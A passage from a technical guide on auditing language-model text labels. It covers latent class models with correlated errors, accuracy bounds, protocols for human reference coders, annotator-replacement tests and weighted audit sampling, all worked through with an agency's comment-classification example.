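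Zhang and Martinez then fitted a standard latent class model, without human labels, to each of the 42 combinations of model, prompt and set, and compared its estimates with the rates computed from the human labels. About 40 of the 42 95% intervals for the false acceptance rate, the share of wrong answers that a model accepted, should have contained the human-based value, but none did. The estimated total of the two error rates was too low in all 42 cases, with a median shortfall of 0.31. Under the standard assumption, ten identical verdicts count as ten independent confirmations, which are most easily explained by a language model that hardly ever errs.

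Their fix gives each item its own probability of a "yes", drawn from a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. The mean of that distribution is the language model's usual "yes" rate for items of the same true category. An extra parameter, ρ, is the correlation between two judgments of the same item. When ρ is 0, this reduces to the standard model, and when ρ is 1, every judgment of an item is the same, so repetition adds nothing. The vote counts follow a beta-binomial distribution, which gives the statistical model its name.

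Estimating ρ requires more judgments per item. With *N* judgments, the data are the shares of items that received 0, 1, 2 and up to *N* "yes" votes, which makes *N* free numbers. The unknowns are the prevalence, two error rates and ρ, so four judgments might seem sufficient. But Zhang and Martinez found pairs of very different situations that produce identical counts with four:

| | Prevalence | False acceptance | False rejection | ρ |
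|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| One situation | 50% | 15% | 10% | 0.50 |
| Another with the same votes | 25% | 38% | 5% | 0.71 |

A fifth judgment distinguishes these two, and five are enough for almost all possible values.

On the easier set, the repaired model's intervals for the false acceptance rate contained the human-based value in 19 of 21 cases. Much of the improvement came from wider intervals, whose average width grew from 4 to 53 percentage points. An agency would have little use for knowing only that its model wrongly accepts between 5% and 58% of items, even if that range were correct.

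The repaired model still underestimates error when correlation is high. In simulations with a true error total of 0.25 and ten judgments per item, its estimate was too low by 0.10 when ρ was 0.75 and by 0.19 when ρ was 0.90. The standard model's estimates were too low by 0.17 and 0.22, so the repair helped very little at 0.90. Under the standard prompt, six of the seven real models had a correlation above 0.7. The intervals in the simulations had poor coverage, 56% and 36%, but they were computed with a different method, so this doesn't contradict the 19 out of 21. Still, the bias in its estimates is a reason to distrust a single figure from the repaired model.

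The repair also needs a model that separates the categories well. Zhang and Martinez call *J* the acceptance gap, because it is the difference between how often a model accepts true items and how often it accepts false ones. Grouping the 42 cases by this gap gives a clear pattern:

| Acceptance gap *J* | Cases | Average error in prevalence | Chance that a true item ranks above a false one |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
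| Below 0.2 | 14 | 33.5 points | 48% |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 5 | 12.0 points | 70% |
| 0.5 to 0.8 | 13 | 4.6 points | 85% |
| Above 0.8 | 10 | 2.7 points | 96% |

In seven cases, *J* was zero or negative, meaning the models accepted wrong answers at least as often as right ones. All seven were on the harder set with a prompt that withheld the reference answer. The method assumes that models accept right answers more often than wrong ones, so it ranked the items in reverse.

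The comment run has a *J* of 0.815, which puts it in the best group, but an error of 2.7 points is about a third of the agency's true prevalence of 8%. The agency would also need human labels to calculate *J*. Zhang and Martinez recommend estimating the gap from a small labelled sample before relying on the method. They warn that their correlations come from one kind of task and one temperature setting, and may not hold for other tasks or for commercial models.

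A few true labels improved the prevalence estimate far more than additional judgments could. When Zhang and Martinez revealed the true labels for 10% of the items, the average error in prevalence fell from 12.2 to 2.7 points across the 35 cases with a positive gap. They chose those items so that the true categories appeared in the right proportions, which an auditor could not do. They acknowledge that this overstates the gain. The labels didn't improve the classification of the remaining items.

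### Modelling the dependence between raters

With several different models as raters, the statistician can add terms for each pair that tends to err together. A pair may share misses to one degree and false alarms to another, so each pair adds two unknowns. Three raters form three pairs, which add six unknowns to the original seven, while the data still supply only seven free counts. Schoneberg, Kreienbrock and Campe (2021), in *An Iterative, Frequentist Approach for Latent Class Analysis*, point out that such a model has no unique solution. An auditor would need at least five raters, with 31 free counts for 31 unknowns, to include both terms for every pair.

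Ignoring the dependence also causes errors. *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* reports simulations in which wrongly assuming independence produced biased estimates and intervals that often missed the truth. Treating one imperfect test as a gold standard did much worse in the same simulations. The comparison is closer for an auditor who uses a second model as the answer key. In the comment run with a correlation of 0.4, the answer key would put the first model's sensitivity at 75%, against 88% from the latent class model and a true 85%. But it would put the overall error rate at 4.9%, which is much closer to the true 4.4% than the latent class model's 2.6%.

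Choosing the right dependence terms is hard. Albert and Dodd (2004), in *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models*, showed that the estimated error rates change with the kind of dependence the statistician assumes. According to a research summary from the US National Institutes of Health, they also found it nearly impossible to use the data to tell the competing models apart. In a follow-up, they found that gold-standard results for even a small percentage of cases made the estimates insensitive to the assumed dependence.

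*Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* recommends specifying the dependence between tests in advance, based on how the tests work. A medical researcher can predict that two antibody tests will fail on the same patients. Nobody has comparable knowledge about language models, and the most correlated pairs of models in Kohli's panel came from different families.

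Okkaoglu, Welton and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Class Log‐Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy*, measured how much it helps to know which tests are dependent. They simulated test results based on studies of HIV, visceral leishmaniasis and childhood tuberculosis, among others. When the fitted model included the right pairs of dependent tests, the estimates were substantially better than under independence, although their quality varied. They also tried including every pair and shrinking unimportant terms towards zero. This worked reasonably well when tests shared errors only among sick patients, but the fit had trouble converging when the dependence was complex. Language models can share both misses and false alarms, so labelling is probably closer to the complex case.

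*Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) models the dependence between language models that act as judges. It uses an Ising model, which in physics describes neighbouring magnets that tend to align. Each judge has its own tendency to vote "yes", and each pair has a coupling that makes the two more or less likely to vote "yes" together. The couplings can differ between true and false items, and when they do, the amount of agreement is evidence of an item's category.

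Balasubramanian and colleagues prove that wrongly assuming judges are independent can greatly increase the error rate. In their constructed case, each judge is better than chance, but for items of one category the judges vote almost as a block, and the block is sometimes wrong. A rule that assumes independence treats the block as overwhelming evidence, so its error rate stays well above zero no matter how many judges vote. A rule that uses the strength of the agreement, in either direction, makes almost no errors once there are enough judges. Their method also did better than the classical methods on real judgments of relevance, toxicity and summaries from six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1.

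*CARE* (2026) takes a related approach, adding hidden factors for influences that affect several judges at once and separating them from the hidden factor for true quality. One version treats the dominant pattern in the judges' scores as quality, which is reasonable if quality is the strongest influence the judges share. If an angry tone affected the agency's models more than the codebook's definition did, this version would treat tone as quality.

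### What the votes alone can prove

A short proof explains why the data cannot settle these choices. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, write the share of items with a given pattern of votes *u* as

*P*(*u*) = (1 − *p*) × *q*₀(*u*) + *p* × *q*₁(*u*),

where *q*₀ and *q*₁ are the shares with that pattern among false and true items. If errors can depend on each other in any way, *q*₀ and *q*₁ can be any distributions. Let both equal *P*. The equation then holds for every *p*, so any prevalence from 0 to 1 is consistent with the votes. This is true for any number of models and any number of repeated answers.

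This solution is implausible for a model that finds most complaints, because it implies that the models vote the same way whatever the truth. But Chen and colleagues show that a mild assumption does not rule it out. Assuming that true complaints get at least as many "complaint" votes as other comments still allows the two to get equal numbers. Without a stronger assumption, an interval guaranteed to contain the true prevalence 95% of the time must run from 0 to 1 at least 90% of the time. To get a usefully narrow interval, the auditor has to assume some definite amount of accuracy.

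A minimum accuracy is sufficient to give a range. If *m* is the share of items labelled positive, *a* the lowest plausible sensitivity and *b* the lowest plausible specificity, then

(*m* + *b* − 1) / *b* ≤ *p* ≤ *m* / *a*.

Suppose the agency is confident that its model's sensitivity is at least 80% and its specificity at least 95%. The model labelled 100,000 comments as complaints. If all those labels are correct but cover only 80% of the complaints, there are 125,000 complaints, a prevalence of 12.5%. If instead the model finds every complaint and wrongly flags 5% of the other comments, the 100,000 consist of 52,632 true complaints and 47,368 false alarms, and the prevalence is 5.3%. Both the true prevalence of 8% and the uncorrected 10% lie within this range.

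This range requires no assumption about independence, but it will not shrink as the agency labels more comments, because it comes from uncertainty about the model's accuracy. For a rare category, the lower limit depends heavily on specificity. With a minimum specificity of 90%, false alarms could account for all 100,000 labels, and the lower limit would fall to zero. Raising the minimum from 95% to 96% would increase the limit from 5.3% to 6.3%.

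When the agency has several models, each gives its own range for the prevalence, and the true prevalence must lie in all of them if the assumed minimums are right. The agency can therefore check those minimums without any new labels. If a second model, assumed to meet the same minimums, labelled only 4% of the comments as complaints, the prevalence could be at most 5.0%. The first model implies at least 5.3%, so at least one of the assumed minimums would have to be wrong.

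Chen and colleagues applied the bounds to 1,000 texts that experts had judged for toxicity, 65% of them toxic. They used cautious lower limits for each model's accuracy, calculated from the expert labels:

| Model | Share labelled toxic | Minimum sensitivity | Minimum specificity | Range for the true share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4 | 56.2% | 75.5% | 82.3% | 46.8–74.4% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 48.3% | 61.5% | 79.7% | 35.1–78.5% |
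| Claude-2 | 27.2% | 30.0% | 81.3% | 10.5–90.6% |

The two weaker models did not narrow GPT-4's range. Keeping only the number of "toxic" votes for each text, not which model cast them, widened the range to 30.8–78.8%. Another 28,194 texts had only these totals, and the upper limit for those texts was 100%. The agency should therefore store every model's label under the model's name, along with every repeated answer, since nobody can recover them from a majority vote.

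The bounds in this example mainly demonstrate the method, because a random sample of 1,000 texts with expert labels would by itself put the toxic share at 65%, give or take three points. The bounds are more useful when the labelled texts come from somewhere else, such as a public collection that stands in for private comments, but then the error rates may not carry over. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) notes that the error rates of models that judge AI agents' work can change with the material the models read, and Lewis and Torgerson make a similar point about medical tests, whose accuracy depends on the population. An agency that measured 85% and 97% on a public collection might reasonably use 80% and 95% for its own comments, and it should be able to explain its choice of margin.

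### When to use these estimates

Latent class estimates are most credible when the raters have different reasons to err. The agency could combine a language model, a keyword rule, and the box that commenters tick to say why they are writing. The keyword rule and the box may be less accurate than a second language model, but a sarcastic complaint that fools the language model could still have the right box ticked. These three raters are much more like the X-ray and the blood test than three language models with the same prompt would be. They still need a reasonably large acceptance gap, and careless commenters who tick the wrong box and write a confusing message would cause some dependence between the raters' errors.

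High error estimates are more trustworthy than low ones, because shared errors usually make raters look more accurate than they are. This happened in all 42 of Zhang and Martinez's cases under the standard model. If the method estimates a 15% error rate for language models that probably share errors, the true rate is likely to be at least that high, and the agency has reason to stop and revise the run. An estimate of 1% would be weak evidence that the labels are good.

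The estimates can also help plan later human review. A rough prevalence estimate is enough to decide how many comments to read, and reviewers can use the probabilities for individual comments to read the doubtful ones first. Errors in these probabilities would make the review less efficient but would not bias the published count, provided the agency does not compute the count from them.

If people can label a random sample and the agency needs only a count, Zhang and Martinez recommend prediction-powered inference or a similar method. Prediction-powered inference corrects the language model's total using the errors found in the sample, and it relies on weaker assumptions than a latent class model. Zhang and Martinez suggest a latent class model that includes the human labels when the auditor also wants error rates or a probability for each item.

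If nobody can read any of the comments, the agency should publish a range and the minimum accuracy it assumes, such as "between 5.3% and 12.5%, provided the model finds at least 80% of complaints and wrongly flags at most 5% of other comments." This range is wide, but readers can dispute its assumptions. If the models' errors had a correlation of 0.4, a latent class model fitted to the same million comments would give 9.8% with a very small margin of error, and the true rate of 8% would be far outside that margin.

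## Getting reference labels when people also err

The agency in the comment run can let staff read its comments, so it does not have to settle for a wide range. It can ask people to label a sample, then count how often the model disagrees with them. But people misread texts, lose concentration and interpret rules differently, and if the agency simply compares the two sets of labels, it will count their mistakes as the model's.

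### How mistakes in the reference distort the measured error

The equation for two models also holds for a model and a person. With two categories, their disagreement rate is the sum of their error rates minus twice the share of items on which both are wrong. The model in the comment run errs on 4.4% of comments. Suppose a coder errs on 5% and the two err independently. Both are then wrong on only 0.2% of comments, and they disagree on 9.0%. An auditor who treated the coder's labels as the truth would report about twice the model's real error rate, and more than half of the errors counted against the model would be the coder's.

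Shared mistakes have the opposite effect, because a comment that fools both the coder and the model looks like a correct label. The result depends on the correlation between their errors:

| Correlation between errors | Both wrong | Measured error (true value 4.4%) |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0.2% | 9.0% |
| 0.25 | 1.3% | 6.7% |
| 0.5 | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| 0.8 | 3.8% | 1.8% |

The measured error is almost right at a correlation of 0.5, but only because the mistakes that only the coder makes happen to add about as much as the shared mistakes hide. It falls below the true error once the model repeats more than half of the coder's mistakes, and the same is true when one model grades another. The auditor cannot tell which row applies from the disagreement rate alone.

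Coder mistakes do more damage when the category is rare. If the coder errs on 5% of complaints and 5% of other comments, the coder's labels, scaled to the whole run, would include 76,000 true complaints and 46,000 false ones. Measured against these labels, the model's sensitivity would appear to be 54% instead of 85%. The agency would also adjust its count from 100,000 to 122,000, further from the true 80,000. Real coders probably make fewer mistakes on comments that are plainly not complaints, but even a 1% error rate on non-complaints would add 9,200 false complaints.

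### A protocol for coders

The coders should work from the same codebook as the model. If they also get spoken advice that the model never received, some of their disagreement with the model will come from the different instructions. They can practise on comments outside the audit sample, discuss the ones they labelled differently, and clarify the codebook. Nakamura and colleagues found that clearer rules can raise agreement sharply. The agency should then finalise the wording and rerun the model with it before the audit begins.

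During the audit, coders should label the comments alone, in random order and without seeing the model's labels. A few test comments with obvious answers will show whether they are paying attention. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, gave each crowd worker two such questions among 20 ordinary ones, and the workers failed 11.6% of the test questions.

Two coders should label every comment, and a third should decide the cases where they differ, ideally by labelling the comment before seeing the other two labels. If each of the three errs on 5% of comments independently, the first two disagree on 9.5%, and the final label is wrong only 0.7% of the time. The effect on the audit is large:

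| Reference | Measured prevalence | Measured error | Measured sensitivity | Measured precision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Perfect labels | 8.0% | 4.4% | 85% | 68% |
| One coder | 12.2% | 9.0% | 54% | 66% |
| Two coders and a third for disputes | 8.6% | 5.1% | 79% | 68% |

For 1,000 comments at three minutes each, the second coder adds 50 hours and the third adds about five. An agency that needs only precision could reasonably skip the second coder, because precision hardly changes in this example.

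Double coding removes slips but not misunderstandings that the coders share. If the correlation between the coders' errors were 0.5, both would be wrong about 2.6% of comments, and the third coder would never see those. Someone with more expertise, perhaps the person who wrote the codebook, should therefore read a random sample of the comments the coders agreed on.

Coders also need an "unclear" option, with a note on whether the codebook or the comment is the problem. If they mark 70 comments in a sample of 1,000 as complaints and 20 as unclear, the agency can report a range of 7% to 9%. Dropping the unclear comments would give 7.1% and hide the ambiguity.

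Dropping these conversations also makes the model look more accurate. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, the 2026 study of conversations from four countries, counting the dropped conversations as mismatches would lower the reported agreement from 88% to about 85%. In 15 of the roughly 23 mismatches, the model had labelled a personal conversation as work. The author read the Urdu and Portuguese conversations in English translation, so mistranslations could have introduced errors into the reference labels.

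A second group of coders can help show how much of the model's error comes from the difficulty of the task. Xu and colleagues give the model's instructions to two people who had no part in making the reference labels and count how often their labels differ from the reference. If the human error rate is *h* and the model's is *m*, they attribute a share *h*/(*h* + *m*) of the model's errors to the task. They calculate this share separately for small and large errors on an ordered scale.

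Using a second group is a good idea, but the formula doesn't account for which items the people and the model got wrong. If each errs on 5% of items, the formula attributes half of the model's errors to the task, whether or not they err on the same items. The auditor can instead check how often the second group also departed from the reference on the items the model got wrong.

### Why coders should not see the model's labels

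Checking a suggested label seems easier than choosing one, so many projects show people the model's label and ask them to approve it. Schroeder and colleagues tested how this affects the reference labels in a preregistered experiment with 410 crowd workers and more than 7,000 annotations.

The main material was 200 excerpts from group conversations in New York about vaccine decisions and community support during the pandemic. Workers applied a codebook with 20 labels, such as "Mistrust or Skepticism". Five people labelled each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three chose it. A control group saw no suggestions. Of three other groups, one saw GPT-4's labels as a plain line of text, one saw them as a line of text that named AI as the source, and one saw them already highlighted on the form. The researchers repeated the plain line of text with suggestions from Llama 3.1 70B, and again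 with excerpts from Boston.

They then used the workers' labels to score the models:

| Reference labels | GPT-4's average F1 | Llama's average F1 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Workers who saw no suggestions | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| Workers who saw that model's suggestions as text | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The models' labels were the same in both rows, so the whole gain came from the change in the reference. The workers' majority chose 40% of the labels GPT-4 had proposed when the form showed no suggestions, and 81–87% when it did, depending on how it presented them. For a label about health education and support, GPT-4's F1 rose from 0.20 to 0.76.

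GPT-4's suggestions also changed what a researcher would have concluded. Without them, workers found four excerpts in which people said they based vaccine decisions on data, which made this the rarest personal motivation. With them, workers found 19, and it tied for second most common.

GPT-4's suggestions did not save time. Workers averaged 54 seconds per excerpt without them and 66 to 79 seconds with them, although part of the difference may come from an extra question about whether the suggestions were helpful. Workers who saw the suggestions felt more confident in their answers.

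The experiment does not show that the suggested labels were worse. The workers agreed only poorly to moderately without help, and some suggestions may have corrected their oversights. But we can't tell whether that happened from a high F1 against the assisted labels, because F1 also rises when workers accept wrong suggestions. The workers were not specialists and the categories were deliberately open to interpretation, so trained staff applying a clear definition may be harder to sway.

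If coders in the comment run would label every comment correctly on their own but accept half of the model's mistakes when they see its labels, the measured error rate would fall from 4.4% to 2.2%. Measured precision would rise from 68% to 84%, and measured sensitivity from 85% to 93%. Using these labels, the agency would correct its count to 90,000 complaints, which removes only half of the error in the original count.

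### Re-reading only the mismatches

A common way to save expert time is to have one person label the sample, compare those labels with the model's, and send only the mismatches to an expert. This catches every coder mistake that the model did not also make. If errors are independent and the expert is always right, the expert would read 9.0% of the sample and find the model wrong in just under half of those cases. The measured error would be 4.2%, close to the true 4.4%.

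The method fails when the coder and the model make the same mistakes, because the expert re-reads only the items where they disagree. When their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the model's measured error drops to 1.9%. The expert can remove errors wrongly counted against the model but can never find new ones, so the measured error can only go down.

The expert should therefore also read a random selection of the matches, without knowing which comments are matches and which are mismatches. In a sample of 1,000 with a correlation of 0.5, there would be about 45 mismatches and 955 matches. The expert would find the model wrong in about 19 of the mismatches. If the expert also read 200 of the matches, about five would be wrong, which scales up to roughly 25 among all 955. The total is 44 errors in 1,000, which is the correct rate. With only five errors found among the matches, the estimate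 would have a wide margin of error. The next section covers how many items to read.

Reviewing only one model's mismatches with the coder also makes the reference unfair to other models. The expert corrects the coder's mistakes only where that model disagreed, so mistakes the coder and the model share stay in the reference. A second model that labels those comments correctly would be marked wrong.

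### When careful readers still disagree

Readers will disagree about some comments even after training and a revised codebook. A third coder can pick one label for each, but that label may reflect the coder's own views more than the comment's content. The auditor can instead define the target as the distribution of human judgments, for example the share of readers who would call each comment a complaint.

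In the earlier case, 70,000 comments are plain complaints and another 20,000 divide readers. If 40% of readers would call each disputed comment a complaint, a majority rule counts 70,000 complaints, and adding up the shares gives 78,000. If 60% would, the majority rule counts 90,000 and the shares give 82,000. This 20-point change in opinion moves the first count by 20,000 and the second by only 4,000. The agency has to say which count it is reporting, because a model could be accurate for one and wrong for the other.

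One randomly chosen reader per comment is enough to estimate the average share. For a fixed number of readings, covering more comments is better than adding readers to each. Finding out which comments are disputed takes many more readers per comment, since three people would all give the same label 28% of the time even when readers split 60 to 40.

Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, tested how many people need to label each item, using 3,113 sentence pairs each labelled by 100 people. Models trained on about ten people's answers per pair matched the full distribution of answers nearly as closely as models trained on all 100. To learn which pairs people disagreed about, models needed answers from 20 to 50 people per pair. These numbers come from small classifiers trained on one task with three categories, so they are only a rough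 guide for an auditor.

Sometimes the disagreement follows group lines, and the agency wants to know how each group judges the texts. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* proposes perspective-driven inference, which estimates a separate average for each group of annotators:

1. The model rates every text, and people from known groups rate a small random batch.
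2. A second program learns from that batch which groups' ratings the model predicts badly.
3. The researchers collect further ratings, with a higher chance of choosing people from those groups.
4. They correct the model's average for each group with the errors they found. Each error counts in inverse proportion to its chance of selection, so oversampling a group does not bias the result.

The test used 1,000 ratings of how offensive some statements were, of which the method could see 200. The aim was a 90% interval for the average rating in each of three age groups, and the researchers repeated the exercise 20 times with GPT-5.2:

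| Method | Intervals that contained the target | Average error | Error for ages 50 and over |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Model alone, no examples | 12% | 20.1 points | 27.9 points |
| Model told to answer as a member of the group | 13% | 19.7 points | 28.4 points |
| Human ratings chosen uniformly, with correction | 95% | 3.9 points | 5.6 points |
| Perspective-driven inference | 95% | 6.0 points | 5.2 points |

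The correction made a very large difference. Choosing the raters adaptively had little effect, helping slightly with the hardest group but doing worse than uniform sampling on average. In simulations, adaptive sampling did better only when people labelled at least 20% of the items. Telling the model to imitate a group could not replace asking the group's members.

The method assumes that the researchers chose groups that matter and recruited people who represent those groups. The second assumption is hard to check here because the "true" averages came from the same 1,000 ratings. In a similar test with politeness ratings, uniform sampling drew about nine of its 200 ratings from people aged 50 and over, which suggests that only about 46 ratings determined the target average for that age group.

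### Could the model replace one of the coders?

If good coders disagree, it is unfair to expect the model to match a reference perfectly. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) compares the model with the coders instead. The test needs at least three people to label the same random sample, usually 50 to 100 items.

The auditor sets one coder aside and checks, for each item, whether the model or that coder agrees better with the others. Ties count for both. Let *ρ*ₘ be the share of items on which the model does at least as well as the coder, and *ρ*ₕ the share on which the coder does at least as well as the model. The model beats that coder if a significance test supports

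*ρ*ₘ > *ρ*ₕ − *ε*,

where *ε* is an allowance for the lower cost of model labels. Calderon and colleagues set it at 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers. The auditor repeats this for every coder, adjusts for the number of tests, and accepts the model if it beats at least half of them.

In this basic form, the test is unsafe for rare categories. Suppose three expert coders label every comment correctly and a model labels every comment "not a complaint". The coders do better on the 8% of comments that are complaints and tie on the rest, so *ρ*ₕ is 1 and *ρ*ₘ is 0.92. The gap of 0.08 is well within the allowance of 0.2, so the model would normally pass with 100 comments despite never finding a complaint. Calderon and colleagues offer a modified version for unbalanced categories, which the agency would need.

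A later test avoids this problem by using agreement corrected for chance. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, draw three human labels for each item, replace one of them with the model's label, and compare Krippendorff's alpha before and after. They repeat this on many random resamples of the items. If *R*ₕ is the agreement among people and *R*ₘ the agreement with the model included, the model passes when

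*R*ₘ − *R*ₕ + 0.1 × (1 − *R*ₕ)

is above zero in at least 95% of the resamples. With three labels per item, this lets disagreement grow by at most a tenth. The test also works when different people label different items, as in most crowdsourcing. If the agency's coders each erred on 5% of comments, replacing one with the model that never finds a complaint would cut alpha from 0.56 to 0.24, and it would fail.

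The verdict still depends on the people. The next table applies the test to the model in the comment run, assuming a large sample and independent errors:

| Error rate of each coder | Alpha among coders | Alpha with the model replacing one | Largest drop allowed | Result |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 5% | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.04 | Pass |
| 1% | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.01 | Fail |

The model's labels are identical in both rows. The model is about as good as a coder who errs on 5% of comments and much worse than one who errs on 1%. An agency could pass the test by hiring careless coders, so it should report who the coders were, how it trained them and how well they agreed. Omar and colleagues advise against running the test if alpha is below 0.2. In their simulations, a model that guessed at random began to pass when alpha was below 0.1.

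Across 20 datasets, models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset, or 35%. The share rose to 47% with each model's best prompt, but trying several prompts on the same items also gives a model more chances to pass by luck. The task mattered more than the model, with every model passing on restaurant reviews and none on judging persuasiveness.

One dataset of images also had trusted labels. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. This is good evidence that the test tracks accuracy when people are 94% accurate, as they were here. It may not do so when people share a misconception, since Omar and colleagues acknowledge that the test cannot detect errors the model shares with the annotators.

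A model that passes on average can still fail on part of the task. Calderon and colleagues found that all the models they tried on pictures of skin lesions passed on questions about colour but struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders. Omar and colleagues ran their test on a set of conversations rated for safety, and four models passed when the annotators were pooled. When the researchers ran the test separately in 13 demographic groups, three of the four failed among Latinx annotators.

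Neither test estimates how many labels are wrong or whether the errors differ between the website and the phone app. Passing either test supports using the model in place of another coder of the same kind, but the agency needs more than that for its count.

### When people may not read the texts

If nobody may read the texts for privacy reasons, the auditor can test the model on a similar collection that people may read. The largest example is OpenAI's 2025 study *How People Use ChatGPT*, which sampled one message from each of about 1.1 million private conversations. A program removed personal details, and then a language model, GPT-5 mini for most tasks, classified each message using up to ten earlier ones as context.

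To validate the prompts, the researchers had people classify a sample from WildChat, the public collection that Anthropic also used, and they report that these labels correlated highly with the model's. Adding an "uncertain" category gave similar overall results. According to a blog commentary on *How People Use ChatGPT*, the sample contained 149 conversations and the human annotators often disagreed with each other. If that number is right, the check could provide little evidence about rare categories. Messages about relationships and personal reflection made up 1.9% of the private data, and a sample of 149 with the same mix would contain about three.

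The larger assumption is that the model makes errors on private conversations at the same rates as on public ones. A different mix of categories doesn't necessarily violate this assumption, but a different kind of text within a category can. Two papers give reasons to expect such differences. WildChat's creators offered free chatbot access to people who agreed to share their conversations, and *Trust No Bot* (2024) warns that this may have attracted more sensitive or disallowed uses. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) calls WildChat probably the best public dataset but notes that heavy users dominate it more than they do a random sample of Microsoft's chatbot users.

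A small difference can be enough to spoil a correction. Suppose the agency could not read its comments and measured the model on a public collection, where its sensitivity was also 85% but its specificity was 98.5% instead of 96.5%. Solving the formula for apparent prevalence with these figures gives

(0.10 − 0.015) / (0.85 + 0.985 − 1) = 10.2%.

The agency would conclude that its raw figure of 10% was about right, when the truth is 8%.

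The auditor can reduce this risk by choosing a stand-in that resembles the private texts in length, language and source, which a program can measure without anyone reading the texts. The stand-in should go through every step of the real run, including any removal of personal details, since that can also cause errors. If the share of texts the model puts in each category differs greatly between the stand-in and the private texts, the error rates may differ too, although similar shares do not prove that the error rates match.

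The agency may also be able to ask a random sample of commenters whether they meant to complain, or whether a coder may read their comment. Those who agree may differ from those who refuse, but their comments would at least come from the collection the agency wants to audit. For categories that depend on the writer's purpose, such as whether a message was part of someone's job, the writer may be a better judge than any coder.

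## Drawing the audit sample

The agency now has trained coders, a finished codebook and enough money for reference labels on 1,000 of its 1,000,000 comments. If staff label the first 1,000 comments to arrive, they will learn how the model did on those comments but little about the rest. The agency can generalise to all 1,000,000 if it selects the sample at random, knows each comment's probability of selection and makes sure that none is zero.

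### Selection probabilities and weights

An audit of only the comments the model labelled as complaints can measure its precision but not how many complaints it missed, because those are all among the other 900,000 comments. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026) prove in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* that no amount of reading in the flagged group can lower the guaranteed upper limit on misses. If the agency read all 100,000 labelled complaints, it would see the same thing whether the other 900,000 comments contained no complaints or only complaints, so the only upper limit it could guarantee is 900,000.

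Farahat (2026), in *Who Is the Regression About?*, describes labels that would have easily passed a precision check. A 7-billion-parameter model marked which of 35,618 LinkedIn job postings offered remote work. Farahat and a language model then read a sample of both flagged and unflagged postings with the salaries hidden. The false-positive rate was below 1% in every group of similar postings, but the model had missed 55% of the remote jobs. The missed jobs paid about 8% more than similar ones the model caught, so the uncorrected labels understated the pay gap between remote and other jobs by nearly 40%.

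Selection probabilities can differ between items as long as the auditor knows them. An item with probability π stands for 1/π items, and the estimated number of errors in the run is the sum of 1/π over the errors found. This estimate is correct on average because each error has probability π of adding 1/π to the sum and otherwise adds nothing, so its average contribution is one. Kim (2026) notes in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* that analysts usually have to guess why values are missing, whereas here the investigator decided which items people would read.

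Suppose the agency draws 311 of the labelled complaints and 689 of the other comments, and the coders find the expected number of errors in each:

| Model's label | Comments | Read | Each one stands for | Errors found | Estimated errors |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| "Complaint" | 100,000 | 311 | 321.5 | 100 | 32,154 |
| "Not a complaint" | 900,000 | 689 | 1,306.2 | 9 | 11,756 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | | 109 | 43,910 |

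The weighted estimate of the error rate is 4.4%, which is correct. Without the weights, the agency would report 109 errors in 1,000, or 10.9%, because it deliberately read more of the comments whose labels were likely to be wrong.

An auditor can also read extra items and leave them out of the error rate. In *An Empirical Study of Downstream Adaptation for Agent Skills* (2026), people checked all 35 records with low-confidence labels as well as a random sample, but the error rates come from the random sample alone. It would also be valid to include the low-confidence records in the error rate as a separate group with a selection probability of 1, so that each counts once.

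Unequal weights have a cost. *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit* (2026) concerns race-blind charging, in which prosecutors decide on cases after software has removed signs of race from the documents. A person checked a sample of 4,879 documents that a language model had already assessed. Short documents had a selection probability of 0.0384 and long ones 0.00715, so a short document stood for 26 documents and a long one for 140. The sample came to 78 short and 25 long documents. A standard measure of the cost is Kish's effective sample size,

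(Σ *a*ᵢ)² / Σ *a*ᵢ²,

where *a*ᵢ is the weight of item *i*. For these 103 documents it is about 56, because the 25 long ones carry most of the weight. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes dashboards that show this figure beside each estimate.

The agency's sample of 311 and 689 comments has an effective size of 828 for estimating quantities unrelated to the model's label, such as the average length of a comment. For the error rate, the same sample is as precise as a random sample of far more than 1,000 comments.

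### Three ways to spend 1,000 labels

The simplest design is a simple random sample, in which every comment is equally likely to be drawn. With an error rate *p* and *n* labels, the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which here is √(0.044 × 0.956 / 1,000), or 0.65 percentage points. Some of this uncertainty is avoidable. The sample contains about 100 comments labelled as complaints on average, but it could easily contain 85 or 115. A third of those labels are wrong, so the estimated error rate rises and falls with their number.

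The agency can remove this source of chance by dividing the run into strata, groups formed before sampling, and fixing the number of labels in each. The model's own label makes a good stratum because the agency already has it for every comment and the error rates differ so much, at 32% among labelled complaints and 1.33% among the rest. If *W*ₕ is stratum *h*'s share of the run, *p*ₕ its error rate and *n*ₕ its number of labels, the estimate is the sum of *W*ₕ times the error rate found in each stratum, and its variance is

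Σ *W*ₕ²*S*ₕ² / *n*ₕ, where *S*ₕ = √(*p*ₕ(1 − *p*ₕ)).

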